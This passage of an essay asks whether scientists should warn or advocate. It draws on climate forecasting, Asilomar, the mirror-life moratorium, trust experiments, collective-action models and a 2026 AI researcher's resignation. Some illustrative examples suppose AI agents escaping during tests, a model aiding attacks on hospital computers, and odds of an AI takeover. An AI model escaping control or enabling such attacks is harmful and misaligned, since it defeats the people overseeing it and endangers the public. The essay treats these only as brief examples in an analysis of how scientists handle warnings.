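Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that scientists are more often biased towards predictions that are too mild than too alarming, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". Sceptics have accused climate scientists of the opposite bias, alarmism, for decades.

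Much of their evidence comes from earlier comparisons of forecasts with events, two of which are described on the French-language site Pieuvre. In 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found that sea level had risen faster than two of the previous three IPCC reports had predicted. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found that scientists had underestimated what would happen on several subjects and overestimated it on none.

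The West Antarctic ice sheet, one of their main cases, shows how a forecast can end up too low without anyone lying. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, the authors couldn't agree on how much faster the ice might slide into the sea, so they left any future acceleration out of their headline range for sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. They explained the omission in the text, but many readers took 59 centimetres to be the worst case.

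Brysse and her colleagues suspect that the norms of science are partly to blame. Scientists value restraint, dispassion and moderation, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a modest one. They also look alarmist if their forecasts turn out too high, but only careful if their forecasts turn out too low.

*Climate change prediction* uses examples chosen with their outcomes already known, rather than a random sample of predictions. It also acknowledges some overestimates, though fewer than underestimates. In 1990 the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing as usual. Actual warming has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC assumed. In 2007 a different IPCC working group published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was badly wrong.

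It's also hard to tell whether low forecasts come from scientists' temperament or their method. If a committee leaves out whatever its members dispute, and most of the disputed effects would make things worse, its forecasts will be too low even if every member is drawn to dramatic claims. The remedy would then be to publish the disputed worst cases alongside the agreed range, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021. The finding can't be used to correct a new forecast either, because scientists who have read about the bias may already have adjusted for it, and the sizes of past errors are little help in predicting the size of the next one.

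### How many scientists campaign

Fabian Dablander and his colleagues emailed more than 250,000 academics in all disciplines to find out how many do anything about climate change beyond their research. *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024) is based on 9,220 answers from 115 countries. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents had engaged in climate advocacy, 23 per cent had joined a legal protest and 10 per cent had taken part in civil disobedience. About half said they would be willing to do some of these things in future.

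These figures are almost certainly too high for scientists in general. Fewer than 4 per cent of the people emailed replied, and the researchers accept that those already involved with climate change may have been keener to do so. If none of the people who ignored the email had ever done any advocacy, the true share would be about 1 per cent, not 29. It is presumably somewhere in between, but the survey doesn't show where.

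The survey's findings about what holds people back are more useful, because they compare respondents with one another. *Going Beyond Research* (Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of barriers. Some make scientists unwilling to act, including a lack of skills and fears of losing credibility or suffering repercussions. Others stop willing scientists from acting, because they have no time, see no opportunity or don't know any groups to join. An organisation that wants more scientists to speak could reduce the second set with little effort by inviting those who are already willing.

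The fear of repercussions has some basis, as Abramoff's case shows. Social Science Space's *Survey Suggests University Researchers Feel Powerless to Take Climate Change Action* (2024) mentions a climate researcher whose German institute fired him after he wanted to return from fieldwork by slower transport instead of flying. Such dismissals seem to be rare, but counting them leaves out the people who stay quiet for fear of being fired.

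### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to splice genes from one organism into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA, and soon many laboratories wanted to try it.

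Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT in April 1974, at the request of the president of the National Academy of Sciences. They drafted a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in Science that July. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer themselves. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Many scientists protested. But everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

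About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. A few lawyers and some journalists came too. According to the organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the main question was whether the pause should end. The scientists decided that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait longer. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the advice into rules for everyone it funded.

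Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, calls the Asilomar meeting "incredibly messy and human" in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), though many scientists remember it as proof that they can govern themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and by Campos's account participants started writing guidelines only when the lawyers brought up liability.

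Campos also says that technical discussion crowded out any talk of who the technology would affect. The organisers had deliberately left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. They asked how to keep a dangerous microbe inside a laboratory, which biologists are well qualified to answer, but not whether anyone wanted the technology, who would own it or what companies would do with it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

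The organisers argue in their defence that a meeting on every issue would have settled nothing, and that the hazard they chose was the urgent one. The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly supports both sides. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the matter. After several months, the panel recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond the NIH rules. This suggests that laypeople could understand the issue well enough to decide, although they reached much the same decision as the scientists.

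No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. James Watson came to regret signing the letter. But in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured him, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses only one. A *mirror bacterium* would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, but one might work much like an ordinary bacterium, and immune systems might not detect it because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. The viruses, predators and antibiotics that kill ordinary bacteria might not harm it. Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but hardly anyone pursued the matter for nearly thirty years.

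In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. None of them was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist. Mirror bacteria ranked near the top of their suggestions. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. The foundation gave a group of researchers a grant to work towards mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at three million dollars, while Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, puts it at four million.

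The people who began investigating the hazard weren't trying to build mirror cells. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to look into mirror life and other dangers. By 2022 he was worried enough to describe the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risks herself.

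On 12 December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science, with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. Two of them estimated in Think Global Health that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. Members of the group had briefed officials at the White House, the UN and the British government before publication to avoid surprising anyone.

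The researchers who gave up the work were therefore not the ones who had started the investigation. Insiders had missed the danger partly because they were excited and partly because chemists and cell biologists didn't follow each other's progress. Once the insiders were convinced, they could say how close the technology was, and people could see that they were abandoning their own project.

Within two years they had persuaded many institutions. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders promised not to pay for research leading to mirror microbes. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life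 "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

The strictest measure so far came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the funding ban to creating mirror organisms. The warning probably explains the footnote but not the policy, which President Trump had ordered as part of a wider campaign against risky virus research. Another footnote says that stopping such research nationwide would require a new law. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore that September, notes that no binding worldwide ban exists and that many of the restrictions don't apply to privately funded work.

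It's not clear that anyone has needed restraining from building a mirror organism. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) says no group is known to be trying to build one. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND report, mentions laboratories that have stated this as a goal.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more study. Others point out that some sugars in existing microbes come in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognise both. Researchers could test parts of the argument without building a mirror bacterium, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term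 Resilience, a British think tank that has listed questions to test this way, told Ireland that this shouldn't be hard. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that immune systems would miss the bacterium rests mostly on inference from how immune systems work.

Scientists also disagree about how early research towards mirror life should stop. Adamala would stop at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell is fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could produce useful drugs more efficiently. He thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science.

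### What it would have cost to stop

The molecular biologists could stop the dangerous work because they were doing it themselves. A moratorium on climate research would hardly have changed emissions, so climate scientists had to persuade other people to give something up. An assessment that governments have approved line by line is useful for that.

Climate scientists had to persuade many people, since nearly everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things from someone who does. In 1974 only a limited number of laboratories could splice genes, and many of them depended on NIH grants, so the NIH could later enforce the rules. The number of people who might someday build a mirror bacterium is small now but will probably grow. The UN board expects progress on mirror molecules to make the task cheaper and open it to more people.

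Money was less of an obstacle for the biologists too. There was no gene-splicing industry when Berg's letter came out, but one was close. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Investors would have opposed a pause two or three years later. Mirror cells once had a practical use in mass-producing mirror molecules, but chemists can now make these in other ways, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that owned them a strategic advantage. Glass told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he still worries a drug company will one day announce a mirror organism and promise that it's perfectly safe.

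Scientists agree about mirror life roughly up to the point where they would have to give something up. Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium, which has few uses, but they disagree about mirror ribosomes, which might produce drugs. Berg's letter was also easy to follow, because it delayed only two types of experiment for a few months.

Frontier AI resembles gene splicing in 1974 in that its builders can stop the work themselves and only a few organisations can do the most advanced work. But financially it is more like fossil fuels, because the labs already sell what they build. A pause would interrupt their main business rather than just two types of experiment or a distant goal.

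## Should scientists advocate, and does it cost them trust?

Police arrested James Hansen at protests against coal, while the IPCC's rules bar its reports from recommending policies. Many scientists think campaigning like Hansen's damages science as a whole. Their argument depends on a testable claim about why the public trusts scientists and a claim about what scientists are entitled to decide, which no experiment could settle.

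### The case for restraint

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought held science together. Scientists judge a claim on its merits and not by who makes it (universalism), share their results (which he called communism), examine every claim critically (organised scepticism), and don't bend their results to serve personal or political interests (disinterestedness). Merton thought scientists behaved this way because their rivals checked their work so closely that cheating rarely helped them, not because they were unusually unselfish.

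Those who argue for restraint point out that most people can't check a climate model and so rely on the scientist having no stake in what it shows. A scientist who campaigns for a carbon tax seems to have a stake, because evidence against warming would now hurt her cause. People who notice this will discount what she tells them, and because few of them can tell one climate scientist from another, they'll discount her colleagues too. On this view, the advocate gets whatever her campaign achieves, but all scientists share the loss of trust.

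Any of these steps could fail. People may trust scientists mainly for their competence, as they trust a doctor who keeps telling them to stop smoking. They may see an advocate as committed but not dishonest. Or they may hold her advocacy against her but not against other scientists.

There is also a democratic argument against advocacy. A hydrologist can estimate how likely a flood is, but whether to spend public money on a flood wall or a hospital depends on what people value, and her values count no more than anyone else's. Edward Teller made a similar point when he declined to circulate Leo Szilard's petition, but he later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, so he can't have thought the principle required scientists to stay silent.

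This democratic objection would hold even if advocacy did not reduce trust in scientists. It might even be stronger, because trusted scientists could more easily pass off their preferences as findings. But it applies to scientists claiming authority over values, not to their speaking. The hydrologist can lobby for the wall if she makes clear which parts of her case come from hydrology.

### How much evidence is enough?

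The case for restraint assumes that scientists can finish the factual work before values come into it. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. We'd want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

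Suppose a researcher at an AI company must decide whether to report that a new model would help criminals break into hospital computers. If the model is harmless, a report delays its release at a cost of $100 million. If it is dangerous, staying silent allows attacks that cost $900 million and that a report would have prevented. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is (1 − *p*) × 100 for reporting and *p* × 900 for staying silent, so reporting is cheaper whenever *p* is above 100 / (100 + 900), or 10 per cent.

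Her colleague thinks a delay would also keep a useful diagnostic tool from patients, and puts the cost of a false alarm at $300 million. His threshold is 300 / (300 + 900), or 25 per cent. If both think the probability is 15 per cent, she will call the model dangerous and he won't, although they agree about all the evidence.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He thought the two colleagues should report 15 per cent and let whoever has to act judge how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey pointed out that scientists usually can't know this anyway, because different people will use the same finding for different decisions. Whether a vaccine is free of live polio virus matters more to someone planning to give it to children than to a vet. Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report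 probabilities. He thought that a scientist who reports 15 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15 per cent, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey didn't think that having a degree of belief involves accepting anything.

Since 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas has shifted the argument to the work scientists do before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides is more likely to overstate the danger, and one who ignores them is more likely to understate it. The researcher at the AI company faces the same problem. If she had counted the tests in which the model nearly broke in, she might have reached 30 per cent, above even her colleague's threshold. She could report both figures,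 but a real assessment involves hundreds of such choices, and no minister could review them all.

Douglas thinks values can legitimately affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but should not replace evidence. A researcher may call a model dangerous on fairly weak evidence because the attacks on hospitals it might enable would be terrible, but wanting her company to slow down doesn't justify calling it dangerous.

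Douglas seems to be right that values affect assessment, so scientists can't become neutral just by avoiding campaigns. But her argument doesn't give them special authority to tell a parliament which law to pass. False alarms also still do harm, and if they cause the public to stop listening, the researcher should count that harm along with the $100 million.

### The duty to warn

If an engineer notices a crack in a block of flats that residents wouldn't recognise as dangerous, most people would say she has to tell them, even if doing so damages her reputation for neutrality. James Franck's committee appealed to this sort of duty in its 1945 report.

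The duty to warn is strongest when nobody else can give the warning. The Manhattan Project's scientists were in that position before Hiroshima. An AI researcher in late 2026 usually isn't, because famous colleagues have been warning the public for years. But she may still be one of the few people who know about a particular test result.

The duty is also mainly to announce the danger. The engineer has to tell the residents about the crack, but she doesn't have to campaign for a new building code. If the landlord ignores her and the residents can't move out, she may have to do more, and it becomes hard to say where warning ends and advocacy begins.

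### Four roles and stealth advocacy

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr described four roles for a scientist whose research bears on policy. Suppose a minister is considering a bill to license AI models. A *pure scientist* publishes test results and takes no interest in the bill. A *science arbiter* answers the minister's factual questions, such as how often AI agents escaped during a test, but won't say whether to license the models. An *issue advocate* argues for licensing. An *honest broker* sets out licensing, outside audits, a ban and doing nothing, explains the likely effects of each, and leaves the choice to the minister. Pielke thinks committees are usually better honest brokers than individuals, who rarely know enough about every option.

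Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate. He objects to *stealth advocacy*, in which someone claims to be reporting only the science while using it to promote a policy. "The science says we must halve emissions" is an example, because no measurement can establish what we must do. The claim rests on an unstated judgement about who should give up what. Opponents of the policy then have a reason to attack the science, and the public can no longer tell which claims are findings.

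He also thinks the right role depends on the dispute. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so knowing its path nearly settles what they should do. In the abortion debate, more facts settle very little because people disagree about values. The debate about extinction from AI is a bit like both. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but people disagree about how much medical progress or wealth they would give up to make it less likely.

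Some conservation scientists reject the sharp line between brokers and advocates. Garrard (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, objects that it relies on an oversimplified idea of objectivity and overlooks the many useful ways to engage the public between the two extremes. A broker who offers four options has also decided which others to leave out. The climate scientist Simon Donner prefers a continuum, where statements that depend more on the speaker's values involve more advocacy. Reporting a temperature is near one end, and urging people to join a particular protest is near the other. Donner's version seems more realistic, but Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy still applies, because scientists can hide where they are on a continuum too.

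### Accuracy and effectiveness

The American climatologist Stephen Schneider described a related problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He felt bound as a scientist to tell the whole truth with all its caveats, but he also wanted to prevent a disaster, which required public support. To win that support, he said, scientists needed media coverage, so they had to offer frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements with little mention of doubt. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence, as if he had admitted that climate scientists lie.

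The passage is uncomfortable even with its last sentence, because balancing honesty against something else sounds like giving up some honesty. Schneider later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also suggested supplementing short interviews with longer articles and books that contain the caveats, though this helps only the people who read them.

A stricter rule would be to include every caveat that would change the listener's decision. A prime minister deciding whether to intervene in AI development needs to know that Paul Christiano assumed no one would intervene when he gave even odds of a takeover, but doesn't need a history of how he arrived at the number.

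### Dr Wilson's opinions

Scientists long argued, with little evidence either way, about whether advocacy reduces trust in them. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment, published in 2017. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each person read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given.

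The post had six versions. In some, Wilson described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for unspecified action on climate change, lower carbon emissions from coal power plants, or more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear power reduced his credibility, as one of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The other versions didn't noticeably harm him or scientists in general. Cutting emissions from coal plants is as specific a policy as building nuclear plants, so the call for nuclear power probably reduced his credibility because it was controversial.

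This is encouraging for advocates, but the test was mild. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. Only about 200 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. The fishery argument is about small losses that add up over thousands of statements, which one Facebook post can't test. In a commentary on the study, Donner warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

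The same research group then varied how controversial the scientist's proposal was. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults an opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only information, added a mild proposal, or added a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring yearly flu shots for everyone.

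Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with giving only information. None of the other seven proposals significantly lowered it, and three raised it by nearly 0.3 points. One of those three was a controversial proposal about severe weather, so controversy doesn't always reduce trust. The researchers later found that they had labelled the credibility scale's eight buttons with only seven numbers. Everyone saw the same mistake, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between groups.

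Later studies mostly agree. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 Viktoria Cologna and her colleagues found that advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective, but not less honest or trustworthy. If that's right, the argument for restraint wrongly assumes that people trust a scientist less when they notice she has taken a side.

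Van Sebille and his team ran their own experiment in January 2025 with 996 Dutch adults. Half read a professor's neutral text about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. The others read a version in which the professor told them to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mostly because he seemed more sensitive and caring, but people who were less worried about climate change tended to find him slightly less credible than the neutral professor. The advocate's text didn't make readers feel more called to act. Replacing garden tiles is also among the least controversial climate measures, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the professor's advice and his personal story.

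Even protesting may do little harm to scientists' credibility. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) asked 2,856 American adults to read about protests against oil and gas drilling. The protests didn't become more persuasive when a scientist endorsed or joined them, and a scientist who joined was no less credible than one who only endorsed them. But *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* points out that no group read about a scientist who stayed out of the protests, so the study can't show whether activism reduces trust.

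Some evidence points the other way. In a 2020 study by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland, people who read that climate change required new policies or changes in their own behaviour tended to trust climate scientists less, according to *Preregistration*, the plan for a large American study of ways to strengthen that trust.

Readers' expectations might explain some of the disagreement. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Rabinovich, Thomas Morton and Megan Birney, who led some readers to believe that climate scientists aim to inform and others that they aim to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among readers who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. Stealth advocacy may therefore be especially damaging to trust, because it depends on people expecting plain information. Pielke's objection was mainly about democracy, but the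 risk of losing trust gives scientists a more selfish reason to say openly that they are advocating.

### When a journal picks a president

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, mostly because of how Donald Trump had handled COVID-19. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected trust. In the summer of 2021, a random half of 4,260 American participants read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

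Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations. That is more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters who hadn't read about it. Their trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

Zhang also measured behaviour by letting participants ask for articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with 23 per cent of those who had. The endorsement didn't noticeably change participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

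Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists in general. Their ratings fell by 0.13 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.16 on impartiality, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the fall for *Nature* itself. This is the best evidence here that when one scientific institution loses trust, other scientists lose some too. But *Nature* is one of the most famous journals, and Zhang doubts that the result applies to less prominent ones. It is also unknown how long the effects lasted, because Zhang questioned people only once. Many voters presumably never heard about the real endorsement.

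*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a similar pattern in a survey taken before and after the March for Science, a series of rallies across America in 2017. Liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' became more negative. The survey wasn't a controlled experiment, so other political news may have contributed to these changes.

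Zhang uses Donner's continuum to explain the contrast with Kotcher's study. Telling people how to vote is close to the continuum's most political end, while recommending lower emissions is further from it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dr Wilson lost credibility for backing compulsory flu shots without telling anyone how to vote. It also matters whether the audience already dislikes the proposal. A scientist who supports a popular policy, or asks for action in general terms, probably risks little with most people. One who backs a party or an unpopular compulsory measure should expect to lose trust, mostly among people on the other side. If she wants to persuade those people in particular, the average loss of trust across the whole public will understate her risk.

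Some people distrust a scientist before hearing any recommendation. In Kotcher's experiment, conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Values in environmental research* refers to evidence that conservatives trust scientists more when their work serves economic production, while liberals trust them more when they study its effects. A scientist who warns about an industry would then face distrust from conservatives even if she proposed no law.

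### Outside the United States

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where science has become a partisan issue. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. In most countries, they found no credible link between political orientation and trust. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, right-leaning people trusted scientists more. The backlash that Zhang measured may therefore be weaker in much of the world, or come from left-leaning people instead.

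Only 23 per cent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on questions of this kind, so fewer than 77 per cent agreed. Support was stronger among people who already trusted scientists, and weaker among conservatives and people on the right. The survey question didn't name a policy, and people who support advocacy in general may change their minds when a scientist calls for a policy that would affect them, such as a ban on cars.

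### What colleagues think

All these studies measured the public's trust in scientists, not trust among scientists. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with other scientists, who may begin to doubt that an advocate's research is objective. Kotcher told Eos (*Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*) that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on scientists to avoid anything that could look like advocacy. A junior researcher may reasonably care more about the opinion of the colleagues who will decide on their next job than about the public's.

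## Why do most worried researchers stay quiet, and when do many speak at once?

A researcher who warns the public may lose her job or her shares, as well as her colleagues' respect. If the warning works, everyone benefits, including colleagues who said nothing. So each worried researcher has a reason to hope somebody else will speak.

### When one warning is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose *N* people all see a danger, and one warning is enough to prevent it. The warning is worth *b* to each of them, and anyone who gives it loses *c*, which is less than *b*. If nobody speaks, they all get nothing.

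Each person wants to speak only if no one else will. If they all follow the same strategy, the only stable outcome (the symmetric equilibrium) is that each person speaks with some probability between 0 and 1. Let *q* be each person's chance of staying silent. Someone who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 people are silent too, which averages *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). She will choose at random only if both options are worth the same to her, which requires *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *N* people stay silent is *q*^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

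Suppose speaking harms a person a fifth as much as the warning benefits them. If only two people know about the danger, each stays silent 20 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither speaks is 4 per cent. If a hundred people know, each stays silent about 98 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is about 20 per cent. The larger group is therefore about five times as likely to stay silent. In a large group, the chance that nobody speaks is close to the ratio of the harm to the benefit (*c*/*b*), so halving the harm roughly halves that chance, while telling another thousand people about the danger barely changes it.

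The model's weak point is its assumption that one voice is enough. If that were true of AI, nobody would have needed to say anything after Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. In practice, a worried researcher has to weigh how much her voice would add. Even if she thinks the danger is extinction, she may see only a tiny chance that one more warning would change any government's policy, while the damage to her career is close to certain. The model also treats the personal risk of speaking as fixed, but it's usually much safer to be the fiftieth person to criticise an employer than the first.

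### A hundred people and one threshold

Another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, published a model in 1978 that allows for this. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of other people who must act before she will. His main example is a crowd of a hundred people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window whatever the others do. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join in. Two rioters are enough for the third, and eventually all hundred are rioting.

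If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. A newspaper would report a lone vandal rather than the mass riot of the earlier example, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

A researcher's threshold also depends on more than how worried she is. A researcher who is terrified of AI but whose visa depends on her employer might wait for fifty colleagues to speak first, while a mildly worried professor with tenure might not wait for anyone. So a long silence is poor evidence that researchers are calm, and a sudden wave of warnings can happen without anyone changing their mind.

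In the volunteer's dilemma, the first warning removes everyone else's reason to speak, but in Granovetter's model, people who were waiting for someone else to go first may then speak too.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to behave as well as they would.

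Much of his post was about silence. In Yeniçağ's Turkish translation, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. He asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to stay quiet because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was trying to lower other people's thresholds for speaking out by telling them that more of their colleagues agreed with them than they could see.

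Coxon gave up some money by leaving Anthropic two months short of the six that employees must stay before any of their shares vest, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower, but he did not allege hidden misconduct and told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

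Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him the same day. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. On 11 September Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report based partly on accounts from a dozen employees.

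The report also quotes messages that Anthropic employees sent each other. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing. The Straits Times' version of the report places the first message in a company chat, while The Irish Times' version, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), places it in a group chat among workers. Managers would be more likely to see a company chat, so if that version is right, these employees weren't hiding their views from their employer. Either way, they already knew that some of their colleagues agreed with them, and now outsiders knew too.

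### Was it a cascade?

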